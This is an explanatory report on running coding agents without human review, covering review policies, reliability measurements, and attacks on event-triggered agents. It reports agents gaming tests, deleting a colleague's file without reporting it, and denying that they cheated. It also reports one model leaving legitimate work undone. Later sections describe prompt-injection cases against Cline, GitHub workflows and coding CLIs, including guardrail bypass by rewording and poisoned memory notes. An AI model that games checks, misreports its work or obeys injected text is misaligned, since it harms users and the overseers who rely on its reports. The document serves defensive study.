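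The other reason is that people cannot read faster just because agents write more. In *party of one for code review*, the programmer Kent Beck makes a related point when he lists the usual arguments for review and says they assume people work at a pace where review is feasible. The software company Assembled provides good evidence of the problem. *Code review bottlenecks*, by its co-founder Wang (2026), reports that after the company adopted coding agents, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16, and engineers opened more pull requests but merged only slightly more. But Assembled responded with an agent that approves only low-risk changes. The queue is a reason for people to read less code, which a team can do without giving up human review.

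Finally, Monperrus claims that mandatory review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their hours on it, and changes often wait more than a day. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for a person to find, while the person's time costs the same. At some point human review must stop being worthwhile, and Monperrus believes that routine changes have already passed that point. The claim depends on how many defects people still catch after an agent has reviewed the code, and Monperrus gives no figure for that.

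Monperrus's proposal is closer to sorting changes by risk than its title suggests. The main difference from the practice of Anthropic's Claude Code team is that he would let agents approve ordinary features and bug fixes, which still need one person's approval on that team.

### Teams that stopped reading

StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' systems, formed a team of three in July 2025 to build software without writing code by hand. One of its rules is "Code must not be reviewed by humans." McCarthy (2026) recounts in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's agents took shortcuts at first. An agent can pass a narrow test by writing `return true`, which reports success whatever happens. Adding more tests was not enough, because an agent can rewrite any test stored with the code.

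The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe how a user would work through the product from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results. The team measures satisfaction, the share of all attempts at all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

The shop might write this scenario: "A customer's discount code expires overnight. In the morning the customer opens yesterday's basket, sees the full price and a note explaining it, and can pay." The 03:00 fix would fail this scenario because it removes the discount without a warning, and nobody would have to read the code to find out. By writing the scenario, the shop also makes a business decision that the agent would otherwise make alone. But the shop can only write it if somebody thinks of expired codes beforehand.

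StrongDM's agents also built working copies of the outside services its product connects to, including Slack, Jira, Google Docs and the login service Okta. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies and cause failures that would be dangerous in the real services. When Willison visited in October 2025, simulated employees were already working through the scenarios, according to his *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026). He compares the hidden scenarios to testing by an outside team. People still decide what the software should do, write the scenarios and correct the system when it goes wrong.

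McCarthy advises spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. Willison put that at $20,000 a month and wrote that the approach would be far less interesting at that price. McCarthy gives no figures for faults or customer incidents, so the account shows that three people can work this way but not how reliable the product is.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three OpenAI engineers began building an internal product in late August 2025 with the company's Codex agent, writing none of the code themselves. After five months, the team had grown to seven, and the product had about a million lines of code, 1,500 merged pull requests and hundreds of users inside the company. Engineers may review a pull request but don't have to. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews and repeats this until they approve the change.

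Other checks replace much of the human reading. Each agent can start its own copy of the app, operate it like a user and search its logs, so it can reproduce a bug and confirm the repair. Fixed rules block forbidden dependencies between parts of the code, and their error messages explain how to fix the problem. Other agents regularly look for code that has drifted from the team's standards, a cleanup that engineers used to spend every Friday doing themselves.

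The review agents needed adjusting too. Lopopolo said in Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that the coding agent at first accepted every review comment, and some changes never settled. The team then let it decline suggestions and told the reviewers to lean towards merging and leave minor problems out of their comments. This keeps work moving but makes the review less strict.

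The engineers set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and read a sample of the code, mostly after it has merged. A person also starts each release and approves a brief test of the app before it goes out, so a bad merge doesn't reach users automatically, as it would at the shop. Lopopolo acknowledged that the codebase was new and that the app did not need to be as reliable as infrastructure. He does not know whether the architecture will stay coherent over years.

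A team can also stop reading code without building a replacement. Atomic Object's *Here’s What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* describes a client team that let developers merge code with only an AI tool's approval. The developers had agreed to ask a person to look at riskier changes and to invest in automated tests. Within a few weeks they had mostly stopped asking, and under pressure to deliver they never got round to the tests. The review tools caught bugs well but rarely suggested a better approach, and the developers lost track of each other's work. The same policy worked better on a small team that shared an office.

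### The cost of waiting and the cost of a bad merge

Lopopolo defends merging with few checks in the way on the ground that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Phoenix (2026), in *Throughput Inverts Merge Philosophy*, spells out the reasoning. A pull request that waits four hours for a reader also delays the changes that build on it and the agents that need the merged code. Meanwhile, an agent may be able to find and fix a mistake in less time than a round of review takes. It is then cheaper to merge without a reader when

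cost of reading + cost of waiting > chance that reading prevents a bad merge × cost of a bad merge

At 40 changes a day, the shop merges 200 in a five-day week. Under the earlier assumptions, 2% of them are faulty and readers catch half of those, so reading prevents two bad merges a week. At 20 minutes per change, reading takes 4,000 minutes a week. Suppose each wait for a reader also takes up 10 minutes of an engineer's time, to remember the change and resolve conflicts with newer code. The total is then 6,000 minutes a week, so reading saves time only if a prevented fault would have taken more than 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, to deal with on average. Most faults in an online shop take far less.

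An average can mislead here, because a few faults cost much more than the rest. It helps to split up the cost:

cost of a bad merge = harm per hour × hours until the repair + work of repairing + damage that remains

Agents clearly reduce the work of repairing a fault. They may also shorten the time it lasts, but that time starts when the change goes live, and nobody can repair a fault before noticing it. Customers would soon complain about a broken search page, but a broken backup has no symptoms until the shop needs it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) reports this problem on a healthcare platform that agents built for an operator with no formal training in software. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.

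Phoenix accepts that merging first works only with strong automatic checks, fast corrections, easy reverts, and enough separation that one bad merge doesn't spoil other work. The Claude Code team relies on quick reverts as its last protection. Between June and September, its merged pull requests more than doubled while the share it had to revert fell by over 40%, according to @IT. These figures suggest that the number of reverts changed little. But people there still approve ordinary product changes, so the figures don't show what happens when nobody does.

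### Where a revert is not enough

The calculation fails when most of the cost is damage that remains.

| What goes wrong | What is left after a revert |
|---|---|
| A clean-up job deletes records | The records are gone unless a usable backup exists |
| A change writes a password or key into a public log | Anyone who copied it can use it until the shop replaces it |
| Checkout charges or pays out the wrong amount | Refunds, disputes and money that may not come back |
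| Software for a brake or a medical pump misbehaves | The injury |

Smaller mistakes can also be irreversible. Google Cloud describes an agent that connected to an outdated system and sent fifty colleagues false emails. For code that handles logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input, Osmani wants a person to review the security risks before the merge, however good the tools are.

Advocates can reply that a team should make fewer actions irreversible. The shop's clean-up job could archive expired codes for a month instead of deleting them. On the healthcare platform, the agents had no access to production data, and changes went live only after a trial in a private copy and the operator's approval. But merged code runs with the product's permissions, so an agent that cannot access the database can still write a job that empties it.

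StrongDM is a hard case because a fault in access control could expose data, and reverting the code would not make that data secret again. Willison wrote that security software was the last thing he would expect a team to build from unreviewed code. The argument that mistakes are easy to undo cannot justify StrongDM's rule, so its test scenarios would have to catch about as many faults as a careful reader does.

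### What the checks can leave out

Tests cover only what somebody thought to specify. In an example from freeCodeCamp, a company was replacing its login system, and an agent connected three new parts of the product to the old one. The tests passed because both systems still worked. A team lead noticed the mistake on a second reading. Only the lead knew the rule that new code should use the new system, and the schedule for the move was in a six-month-old Slack thread.

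Lopopolo suggests writing such rules down where agents will find them. When a missing time limit on a network call causes an alert, Codex can fix that call and add a rule to the documentation that every network call needs a limit. This works well for repeated mistakes, and human reviewers also forget rules. But somebody has to notice the first mistake, and at that company it took a human reader. Monperrus would keep human review for changes that depend on requirements agents have not received, but an agent cannot easily recognise a requirement it has never seen. If people read a sample of changes after merging, as at OpenAI, they might find some of these cases in time.

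An agent may also repeat its own mistake in the tests it writes, so the tests pass anyway. StrongDM addresses this by hiding test scenarios from the agents that write the code. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou has many review agents try to break each change in different ways. An author has to get everything right at once, while a reviewer needs to find only one problem, so Danjou expects a varied group to catch what no single agent catches reliably. Agents built on one model can share blind spots, so Danjou also relies on fixed checks written by a person and takes a final look.

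The healthcare operator checked its tests by deliberately recreating a fault and confirming that the matching test failed. This takes little effort and catches tests that always pass, but it did not prevent every problem with the checks. One audit stopped running without raising an error. A report counted only the checks that had produced a result, so if 20 of 100 checks never ran and the other 80 passed, it would have shown a perfect score. The worst incident came from a monitor that misclassified long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that a team has to limit what a check can do on its own, as well as ask whether it is right.

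### Who answers for unread code

A vendor might tell a customer that agents wrote its product, that other agents tested it against copies of the customer's services, and that it scored above the vendor's threshold. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) explains that the customer has no standard for judging that answer. If the product fails, it is unclear whether the engineers who designed the system, the company that made the model or the seller should pay.

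Monperrus would keep a named person responsible for code where the law requires one, and would handle ethical questions when setting requirements and monitoring the product. Osmani argues that every change needs a person who decides to ship it and answers for it, but that this person can choose how closely to read it. For event-triggered work, the organization would have to name an owner for each automation, since nobody requests each change it makes.

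A vendor could also accept responsibility through a contractual warranty based on its scenarios and scores. In February, Stanford Law School knew of no vendor that had done so, and insurers had no category for the risk. Ordinary software contracts already disclaim most liability even when engineers have read every line, so reading the code has never given customers much legal protection, but it has given them a vendor whose staff can explain a failure. At OpenAI, Codex investigates outages using the logs and dashboards it wrote, so the engineers may depend on it for that explanation.

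## How reliable an unattended run is

The three views on who should check agents' work rest partly on different guesses about how often an unattended run does its job and reports accurately on it. If 999 runs in 1,000 do both, reading every change wastes most of the reviewers' day, but if one in five fails, a team that reads nothing is taking a large risk with its product. A team cannot work out its own rate from its list of finished runs, because that list mostly records things other than whether a run did its job and reported accurately.

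### What "Succeeded" means

Claude Code marks each finished run as Succeeded, Failed or Cancelled. Anthropic says these labels describe how the session ended, not whether Claude completed the work. A run is marked Succeeded if Claude Code reported no failure in the session. Somebody has to open the transcript to find out whether the network rules blocked a request, a connector's tool was missing or part of the job was left undone.

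The shop's 03:00 run could end in at least four ways:

| What the agent did | Its description of the fix | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs and fixed the cause | Accurate | Succeeded |
| Could not reach the logs, so guessed from the code | Admits that it had no logs | Succeeded |
| Could not reach the logs, so guessed from the code | Cites the logs as evidence | Succeeded |
| Crashed before opening a pull request | None | Failed |

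An engineer can work with the second result because it comes with a warning. The third is the worst of the four, and the list shows it the same way as the first.

Archiving the session of a successful run also changes the run's status to "Cancelled", so tidying the list lowers the apparent success rate.

An engineer who suspects a problem can ask Claude about it, for example with `/schedule why did my nightly review do nothing this morning?` Claude reads the run's log and explains what happened, including tool errors and permission denials. This helps only with runs that somebody already doubts. For other runs, the shop could require evidence that a simple program can check. For instance, the instructions could require the agent to quote the newest entry it read in the log service, and a script could flag the run if that entry isn't there.

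### How long a job an agent can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can complete is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of their successful attempts to get the task's length. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%. Task length here indicates difficulty, and an agent usually finishes several times faster than the person did.

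In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Most event-triggered jobs would take a person far less than 27 hours, so agents should succeed at them much more than half the time. A team needs to know how much more before it stops watching, but METR does not publish that figure. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

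An agent with a 50% success rate across many jobs may still succeed or fail consistently on a particular one. METR looked at how GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest. An automation repeats more or less the same job, so it may belong almost entirely to one of these groups, and the team can't tell which from a general success rate.

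The team therefore has to test each automation separately, and a few trials are not enough. An automation that fails one time in ten will pass six trials in a row 53% of the time. To be reasonably sure that the failure rate is below 3%, the team needs about 100 runs without a failure. That takes more than three months for a nightly job, though the team could replay old events and finish in a day.

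The horizons are rough estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures with the uncertainty in the human times included. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For the newest figure, that means the true horizon could be between 12 and 62 hours.

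METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, since they are self-contained and a program scores them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when somebody judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Its November update added tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The shop's agent faces both kinds of work in one small fix. A program can check whether checkout still crashes, but deciding whether a customer should keep an expired discount takes judgment.

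### Success on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without human intervention. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

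Those figures count only unaided work, which is the right measure for a run that nobody watches. In an earlier OpenAI report, from September, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Many of those tasks would presumably have failed without that help.

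In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Naam is arguing against forecasts of very fast progress, and both figures come from AI research, not from small fixes to a mature product. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes testers who don't know the project. Naam notes that an expert might be up to ten times faster, so a 27-hour task could take that expert under three hours.

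Even so, the figures from real work are the better guide to triggered runs, which also involve unclear requests and broken tools. Given these figures, it is hard to defend merging an agent's larger changes without review. They are less informative about five-minute jobs, which is where most automations start.

### Six faulty runs a day

Small failure rates add up within a run and across a day. As a made-up example, suppose a run takes 20 steps, such as finding the right log, reading it and locating the function, and the agent gets each step right 98% of the time. If the steps are independent and one wrong step spoils the run, the run succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98^20).

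Agents do better than this when they can notice their own mistakes. If a failing test or an error message leads the agent to repair half of its wrong steps, each step is effectively 99% reliable and the run succeeds 82% of the time. For 97% of runs to succeed, each step would have to be about 99.85% reliable. Good tests therefore help the agent recover during the run, as well as catching some bad changes at the end.

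Suppose a larger shop has 200 runs a day and 97% of them are good. That leaves 6 faulty runs a day, or 30 in a working week, and only about one day in 440 would have none. If two of the six crash, the list shows two failures, and the other four look like the 194 good runs. Reading every transcript for three minutes would take ten hours. Reading one in ten would take one hour and catch, on average, fewer than one of the six.

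The independence assumption probably makes this look worse than it is. If one automation is badly set up and fails all five of its daily runs, an engineer who finds one faulty run can fix all five with one edit to the instructions. Six unrelated faults would take much more work to find and fix. A team should therefore sample runs from every automation, rather than at random from the whole day, and check recently changed automations more closely.

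### Cheating, and reports that are not true

In some faulty runs, the agent satisfies the check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent told to make the tests pass can delete the failing test, and the run will end normally.

The AI safety startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

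Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Some of the rates below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The last column applies the rates to the 200 hypothetical runs.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Out of 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 8 |
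| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 102 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 126 |

The figures in the last column are probably too high for most teams, since many routine jobs offer no obvious shortcut. The averages also don't show which jobs are risky. A rate of 8% could mean that the agent always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. Models differ so much that a team's choice of model may matter more than anything it writes in the instructions. A team should check a cheap model's cheating rate before using it for high-volume automations.

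How a team defines success also affects reliability. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before any of them could see a teammate's work. Many automations have this kind of goal. For example, Cursor can start an agent when a CI check finishes, and the obvious instruction is to get a failed check to pass.

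Cheating also spread. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". On a new problem where agents couldn't see teammates' work, the cheating rate was 70% for those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that hadn't. Vaid's agents shared a record of submissions, and a repository's history is a similar record. If one night's agent gets the build to pass by skipping a test, the next night's agent can find that change in the history. Closing the pull request may not prevent this, because an agent with access to closed pull requests can still read it.

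Asking an agent whether it cheated is a weak check. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. So an agent's own description of a pull request is poor evidence when the agent has cheated.

The record of the run is better evidence. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. An incident that left no trace is unlikely to appear in the collection, but the finding is still a good reason to keep transcripts and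 have something read them.

Users may run into overeager agents more often than outright cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. About 43% concerned overeagerness, 17% destructive actions and 6% reward hacking. About 79% of the incidents did little or no lasting damage, and 3.4% were severe. The complaints are unverified, and nobody knows how many runs went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They also come mostly from people who noticed the problem, which is harder when nobody is watching the run.

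### Finding the cause of a failure

Companies promote incidents as a good trigger for agents but say little about how often an agent finds the right cause. Ma gave no figures for Cursor's incident agent. Sentry measured how often engineers acted on Seer's pull requests, but closing one because the diagnosis was wrong also counts as acting on it.

The nearest figure in OpenAI's data is the 79% for monitoring training runs, which also involves watching a long process and noticing when something goes wrong. But that is not the same as explaining why a checkout crashed. Help Net Security reports that agents at OpenAI now do some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do, and that people use the human support channels less. This suggests that the agents' answers are often useful, but it doesn't show how many are right.

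A correct diagnosis is itself hard to define. The shop's agent blamed the crash on the previous afternoon's change to the discount lookup, but a colleague might blame the clean-up job that deleted codes still in customers' baskets. The crash required both, and fixing either would stop it, so a passing test can't show which diagnosis was better.

How accurate the agent has to be depends on how its diagnosis is used. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a correct diagnosis saves the engineer on duty 30 minutes and a wrong one wastes 45 minutes on a false lead. The agent saves time overall if it is right more than 60% of the time, since 30 × 0.6 = 45 × 0.4. If a wrong diagnosis wastes 90 minutes, the agent has to be right more than 75% of the time. An agent that is right 80% of the time would save the engineer time in both cases, but it would be a bad choice to merge its own fixes at night,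 because one in five would rest on the wrong cause.

The shop can measure this for itself using 30 past incidents with known causes. For each one, it restores the code to the moment of the alert, gives the agent the alert and the logs, and compares the agent's answer with the cause the engineers found. Somebody has to remove the later commits, tickets and chat messages first, or the agent will find the repair and report it as a diagnosis.

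### What an automation makes easier and harder

A good automation is narrower than a benchmark task. It does one job, often in a few minutes, and a test can show whether the job is done. Unlike a task that agents attempt once, it runs repeatedly, so the team can use each failure to improve the instructions for later runs. If the instructions let the agent do nothing, as Cursor recommends, it is less likely to force a fix, and the team can expect fewer but better proposals.

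However, the agent has nobody to ask. In a conversation, it could ask whether expired codes should still work and get an answer in ten seconds. In an unattended run, it has to guess or stop, and its guesses are rarely obvious in the finished code. METR's human testers lack context too, so its time horizons already describe something like a new hire's work, except that a new hire can ask a colleague.

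A fault can also recur every night. Suppose the shop's discount code rounds the total when it should round each item, and an automation adds one test for untested code each night. The agent has no information about which rounding the shop intended, so it writes a test that expects what the code does now. Every run is reported as a success, and every test passes. After 30 nights the shop has 30 tests that expect the wrong total. When an engineer corrects the rounding, all 30 fail, and an agent that starts on failed CI may restore the bug to make them pass.

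Reading every test would prevent this, but someone would have to do it each night. It would take less time for the agent to list the business rules it assumed, such as "discounts round on the total", in one file that a person checks once a week. Correcting a rule there fixes it for every later run, though someone still has to change the tests that earlier runs wrote.

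## When the triggering event was written by a stranger

An agent can fail by accident, as when a nightly automation writes 30 tests that lock in a rounding bug, but it can also fail because someone who wants it to misbehave wrote the text it reads.

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, by putting an instruction in a bug report, web page or comment that the agent then obeys as if its owner had written it. An engineer who prompts an agent and watches it work may notice if it does something odd. When an event starts the agent, the attacker may be able to choose a time when nobody is watching, such as 03:00, and can easily try again.

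A stranger without access to the code can still write text that the agent reads. For example, when a customer enters a discount code that the shop cannot find, the error log may record exactly what the customer typed, and the agent that investigates the alert will read it.

| What starts the run | Who can write text that the agent reads |
|---|---|
| A pull request from a colleague's branch | Colleagues |
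| An issue or comment in a public repository | Anybody with a GitHub account |
| A message in the team's Slack | Colleagues, and anybody whose words a bot copies into the channel |
| A checkout error | Anybody who can type into the shop's checkout |
| A nightly timer | Whoever wrote the issues, logs or web pages that the agent opens |

### Three cases

In December 2025, the team behind Cline, an open-source coding agent, added an automation that started Claude to sort incoming reports whenever somebody opened an issue. Any GitHub user could therefore start an agent that could run shell commands. In *Post-mortem*, the company's account, Rizwan (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

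The automation's permissions looked modest, since it could read the code and edit issues but not change the code. However, it shared a cache (files that GitHub saves to speed up later jobs) with the nightly job that published new versions of Cline. Somebody who took over the issue-sorting agent could tamper with the cache and use it to reach the publishing credentials. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he published the finding on 9 February. Cline removed the automation within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry where developers download JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active.

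Eight days later an outsider used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. Cline replaced that version after about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads (The Hacker News, 2026). The damage was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the attacker changed nothing else, but they could have used the token to publish malicious code. Cline has since stopped using AI to sort issues, and if it brings the feature back, the AI will have read-only access and no shell. Cline no longer uses caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and it has stopped using long-lived npm tokens. It also tests whether old credentials still work, because the npm page its staff had checked showed no active tokens even though the one the attacker used still worked.

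The other two cases are demonstrations by security companies. Levi's *GitLost* describes how Noma Security made GitHub Agentic Workflows leak private files in mid-2026. The attacker only had to open an issue in an organisation's public repository. Noma's test automation could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post comments. The issue looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent answered it by publicly posting the contents of a private file. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change of wording got past them, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

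The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the problem had no code fix and that GitHub had not added the documentation warning that Noma proposed. However, GitHub requires a separate token for access to other repositories, so a team that never creates one would not expose its private code this way.

In August, Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, with default settings, and that a single issue from an outsider could be enough for an attack. According to SC Media, the Claude Code flaw could have exposed tokens and let an attacker change the repository. The Gemini CLI flaw exposed credentials and received the maximum severity score of 10. All three vendors have issued fixes, but Novee found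 similar configurations in other projects.

### How common real attacks are

Attacks seem to be rare so far. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that agents receive but GitHub does not display to people. It found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to use the agent for a side job, and eight tried to forge its verdict, for example by making a triage agent pass an issue it should have held. The true number is higher, since the search left out attacks written in visible text.

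The average is also a poor measure of the risk to a well-known project. Nineteen of the attacks targeted repositories of six large companies, including four against Gemini CLI's. In nine cases the hidden text named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project's automation first.

Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 attacks to five recent models, with simulated tools so that nothing could leak. Four models never followed the attackers' instructions. The smallest and fastest, GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out all or part of eight attacks (19%), mostly while acting as an issue-sorting agent. This is a problem because a small, fast model is the natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, so those attacks failed, but the legitimate work didn't get done either. These rates are rough because each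 model faced each attack only once and the setups only approximated those of the real projects.

### What each defence stops and misses

In May 2025 researchers used an issue in a public repository to make an agent leak private information, much as Noma did a year later. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* calls the combination behind the attack a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Most defences try to remove one of the three.

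**Refusing outside code.** Outside contributors usually open pull requests from a fork, their own copy of the repository. Cursor does not run pull-request triggers on forks, because the run would execute outside code with the repository's permissions. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes the same default for agentic workflows, which a team can relax for chosen forks or for all of them. Neither default covers issues, where Nakibly and Babo found 39 of the 43 attacks. Cursor does run triggers on fork pull requests that have already merged, since the run then starts from code the team has accepted. For other cases, it suggests pushing the outsider's branch to the team's own repository, but this removes the protection if the colleague who pushes the branch hasn't read it.

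Anthropic labels the text of a web request as untrusted data, which is useful if a task's token leaks, since anyone with the token can send such text. But the shop's agent has to use that text to investigate the alert it describes, while ignoring any orders in it. The label helps the model do this but cannot force it to. It also covers only the text in the request. If the agent then opens the logs or a linked issue, Anthropic handles that material as in any other session.

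**Limiting what the agent can do.** GitHub relies less on the model's judgment. The security design in GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it has. The agent gets no write access or stored secrets. Even the key for the language model stays in a separate container, which forwards the agent's requests. Anything the agent tries to publish is held until it has finished. Ordinary programs then check that the team approved that type of output in advance, limit the number of outputs (to three pull requests, say), and remove unwanted content such as web addresses.

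A separate scan then looks for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. With these limits, a stranger who completely fools an issue-labelling agent still cannot make it open a pull request. But an allowed output can still do harm, as Noma's public comment did. The scan should catch such a comment, but it uses a language model, which the stranger's text may also mislead.

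**Hiding strangers' text.** A team can also keep untrusted text from reaching the agent. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains how GitHub ranks content by its author and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. An agent that tidies code might see only merged work, while one that writes documentation might also see comments from project members. Filtering protects issue-sorting agents least because they have to read what strangers write, and attackers target these agents most often.

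The filter does not yet stop an agent from copying private data to a public place. It also treats everything in a private repository as approved. If the shop's support form filed customer complaints as issues in its private repository, the filter would treat a stranger's words as approved.

The filter may also save money. GitHub warns open-source maintainers in *Example* that anyone can open an issue and start a run that uses computing time and tokens. But a filter that only hides the text doesn't stop the run from starting, so a maintainer also needs a condition on the trigger.

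**Restricting the network.** An allowlist of approved sites stops an agent from sending secrets straight to an attacker's server, but not from leaking them through an approved site where outsiders can see what it sends. After the first Claude Code flaw, Novee found another that let data out through requests to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Noma didn't need an outside site because the agent posted the private file on GitHub.

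The remaining defence is to limit what the agent can access. Nakibly and Babo advise against giving an issue-sorting agent a shell it doesn't need or a token that can push code, and they would keep stored secrets out of any job that an outsider can start. An attacker would gain most from a Claude Code scheduled task that a senior engineer set up, since it has that engineer's access. Anthropic advises storing the keys for outside services as network secrets, since anyone who uses the environment can see its ordinary variables. Team-owned Cursor automations use a shared service account instead of personal logins, but they all have whatever access that account has.

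Cline's automation had narrow permissions, but the shared cache provided a way around them. A team therefore has to check which storage, machines and accounts its automations share with more powerful jobs. Short-lived credentials would also have helped, since a token that expired within a day would have been useless eight days after Khan's disclosure.

### Notes that carry over into later runs

Cursor warns that an automation that reads untrusted input may save misleading or malicious notes that affect later runs. Suppose a stranger's text leads the shop's agent to record that one kind of payment error is harmless. The engineer on duty might reject that night's pull request, but the note would remain, and the next night's agent might ignore a real fault. Cursor keeps these notes outside the repository's files, so the pull request does not show them. The shop can turn off memory for any automation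 that reads outside text, or have someone check the notes regularly.

Agents can pass bad instructions to each other even without a memory feature. SC Media reports that in OpenAI's Codex repository, an attacker could have made one agent create a file that manipulated a second agent.

Some projects also use public threads as shared memory for their agents. Nakibly and Babo found 178 that coordinate agents through hidden comments, for instance to claim a task so that other agents leave it alone. Across ten projects, 47 of these comments recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can write the same thing, so the program that reads the comment has to check who posted it. Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the projects do this, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real hidden comments.

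On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. A nightly agent that works through old issues could therefore read an instruction that a stranger left months earlier.

### When the first human check comes after the run

Reading every pull request would not have protected Cline, because the attacker never needed to change its source code. Rizwan traced every commit from the period to a team member or to a contribution the team had reviewed. Rejecting the agent's change does not undo a leak, so the team has to replace the leaked secret and confirm that the old one no longer works.

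Reading the code does help when the attacker wants to alter the product. Nakibly and Babo describe a small game whose owner had an agent build features that players requested. One request contained a hidden instruction to award the player a million points and conceal this during review. The award would have had to appear in the code, where a careful reader could have found it.

Teams that favour human review can also do it before the run. Pi's maintainers approve an issue before they accept a newcomer's code, and GitHub lets a maintainer endorse an outsider's post with a label or an emoji so that agents may read it. But a maintainer who reads the post on GitHub's website does not see hidden text, and could approve an attack without knowing it. The team should remove hidden text from outsiders' posts before the maintainer reviews them. In Nakibly and Babo's test, no model obeyed an attack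 after they removed the hidden text. They recommend keeping hidden text written by the project's own members and bots, since some automations depend on it.

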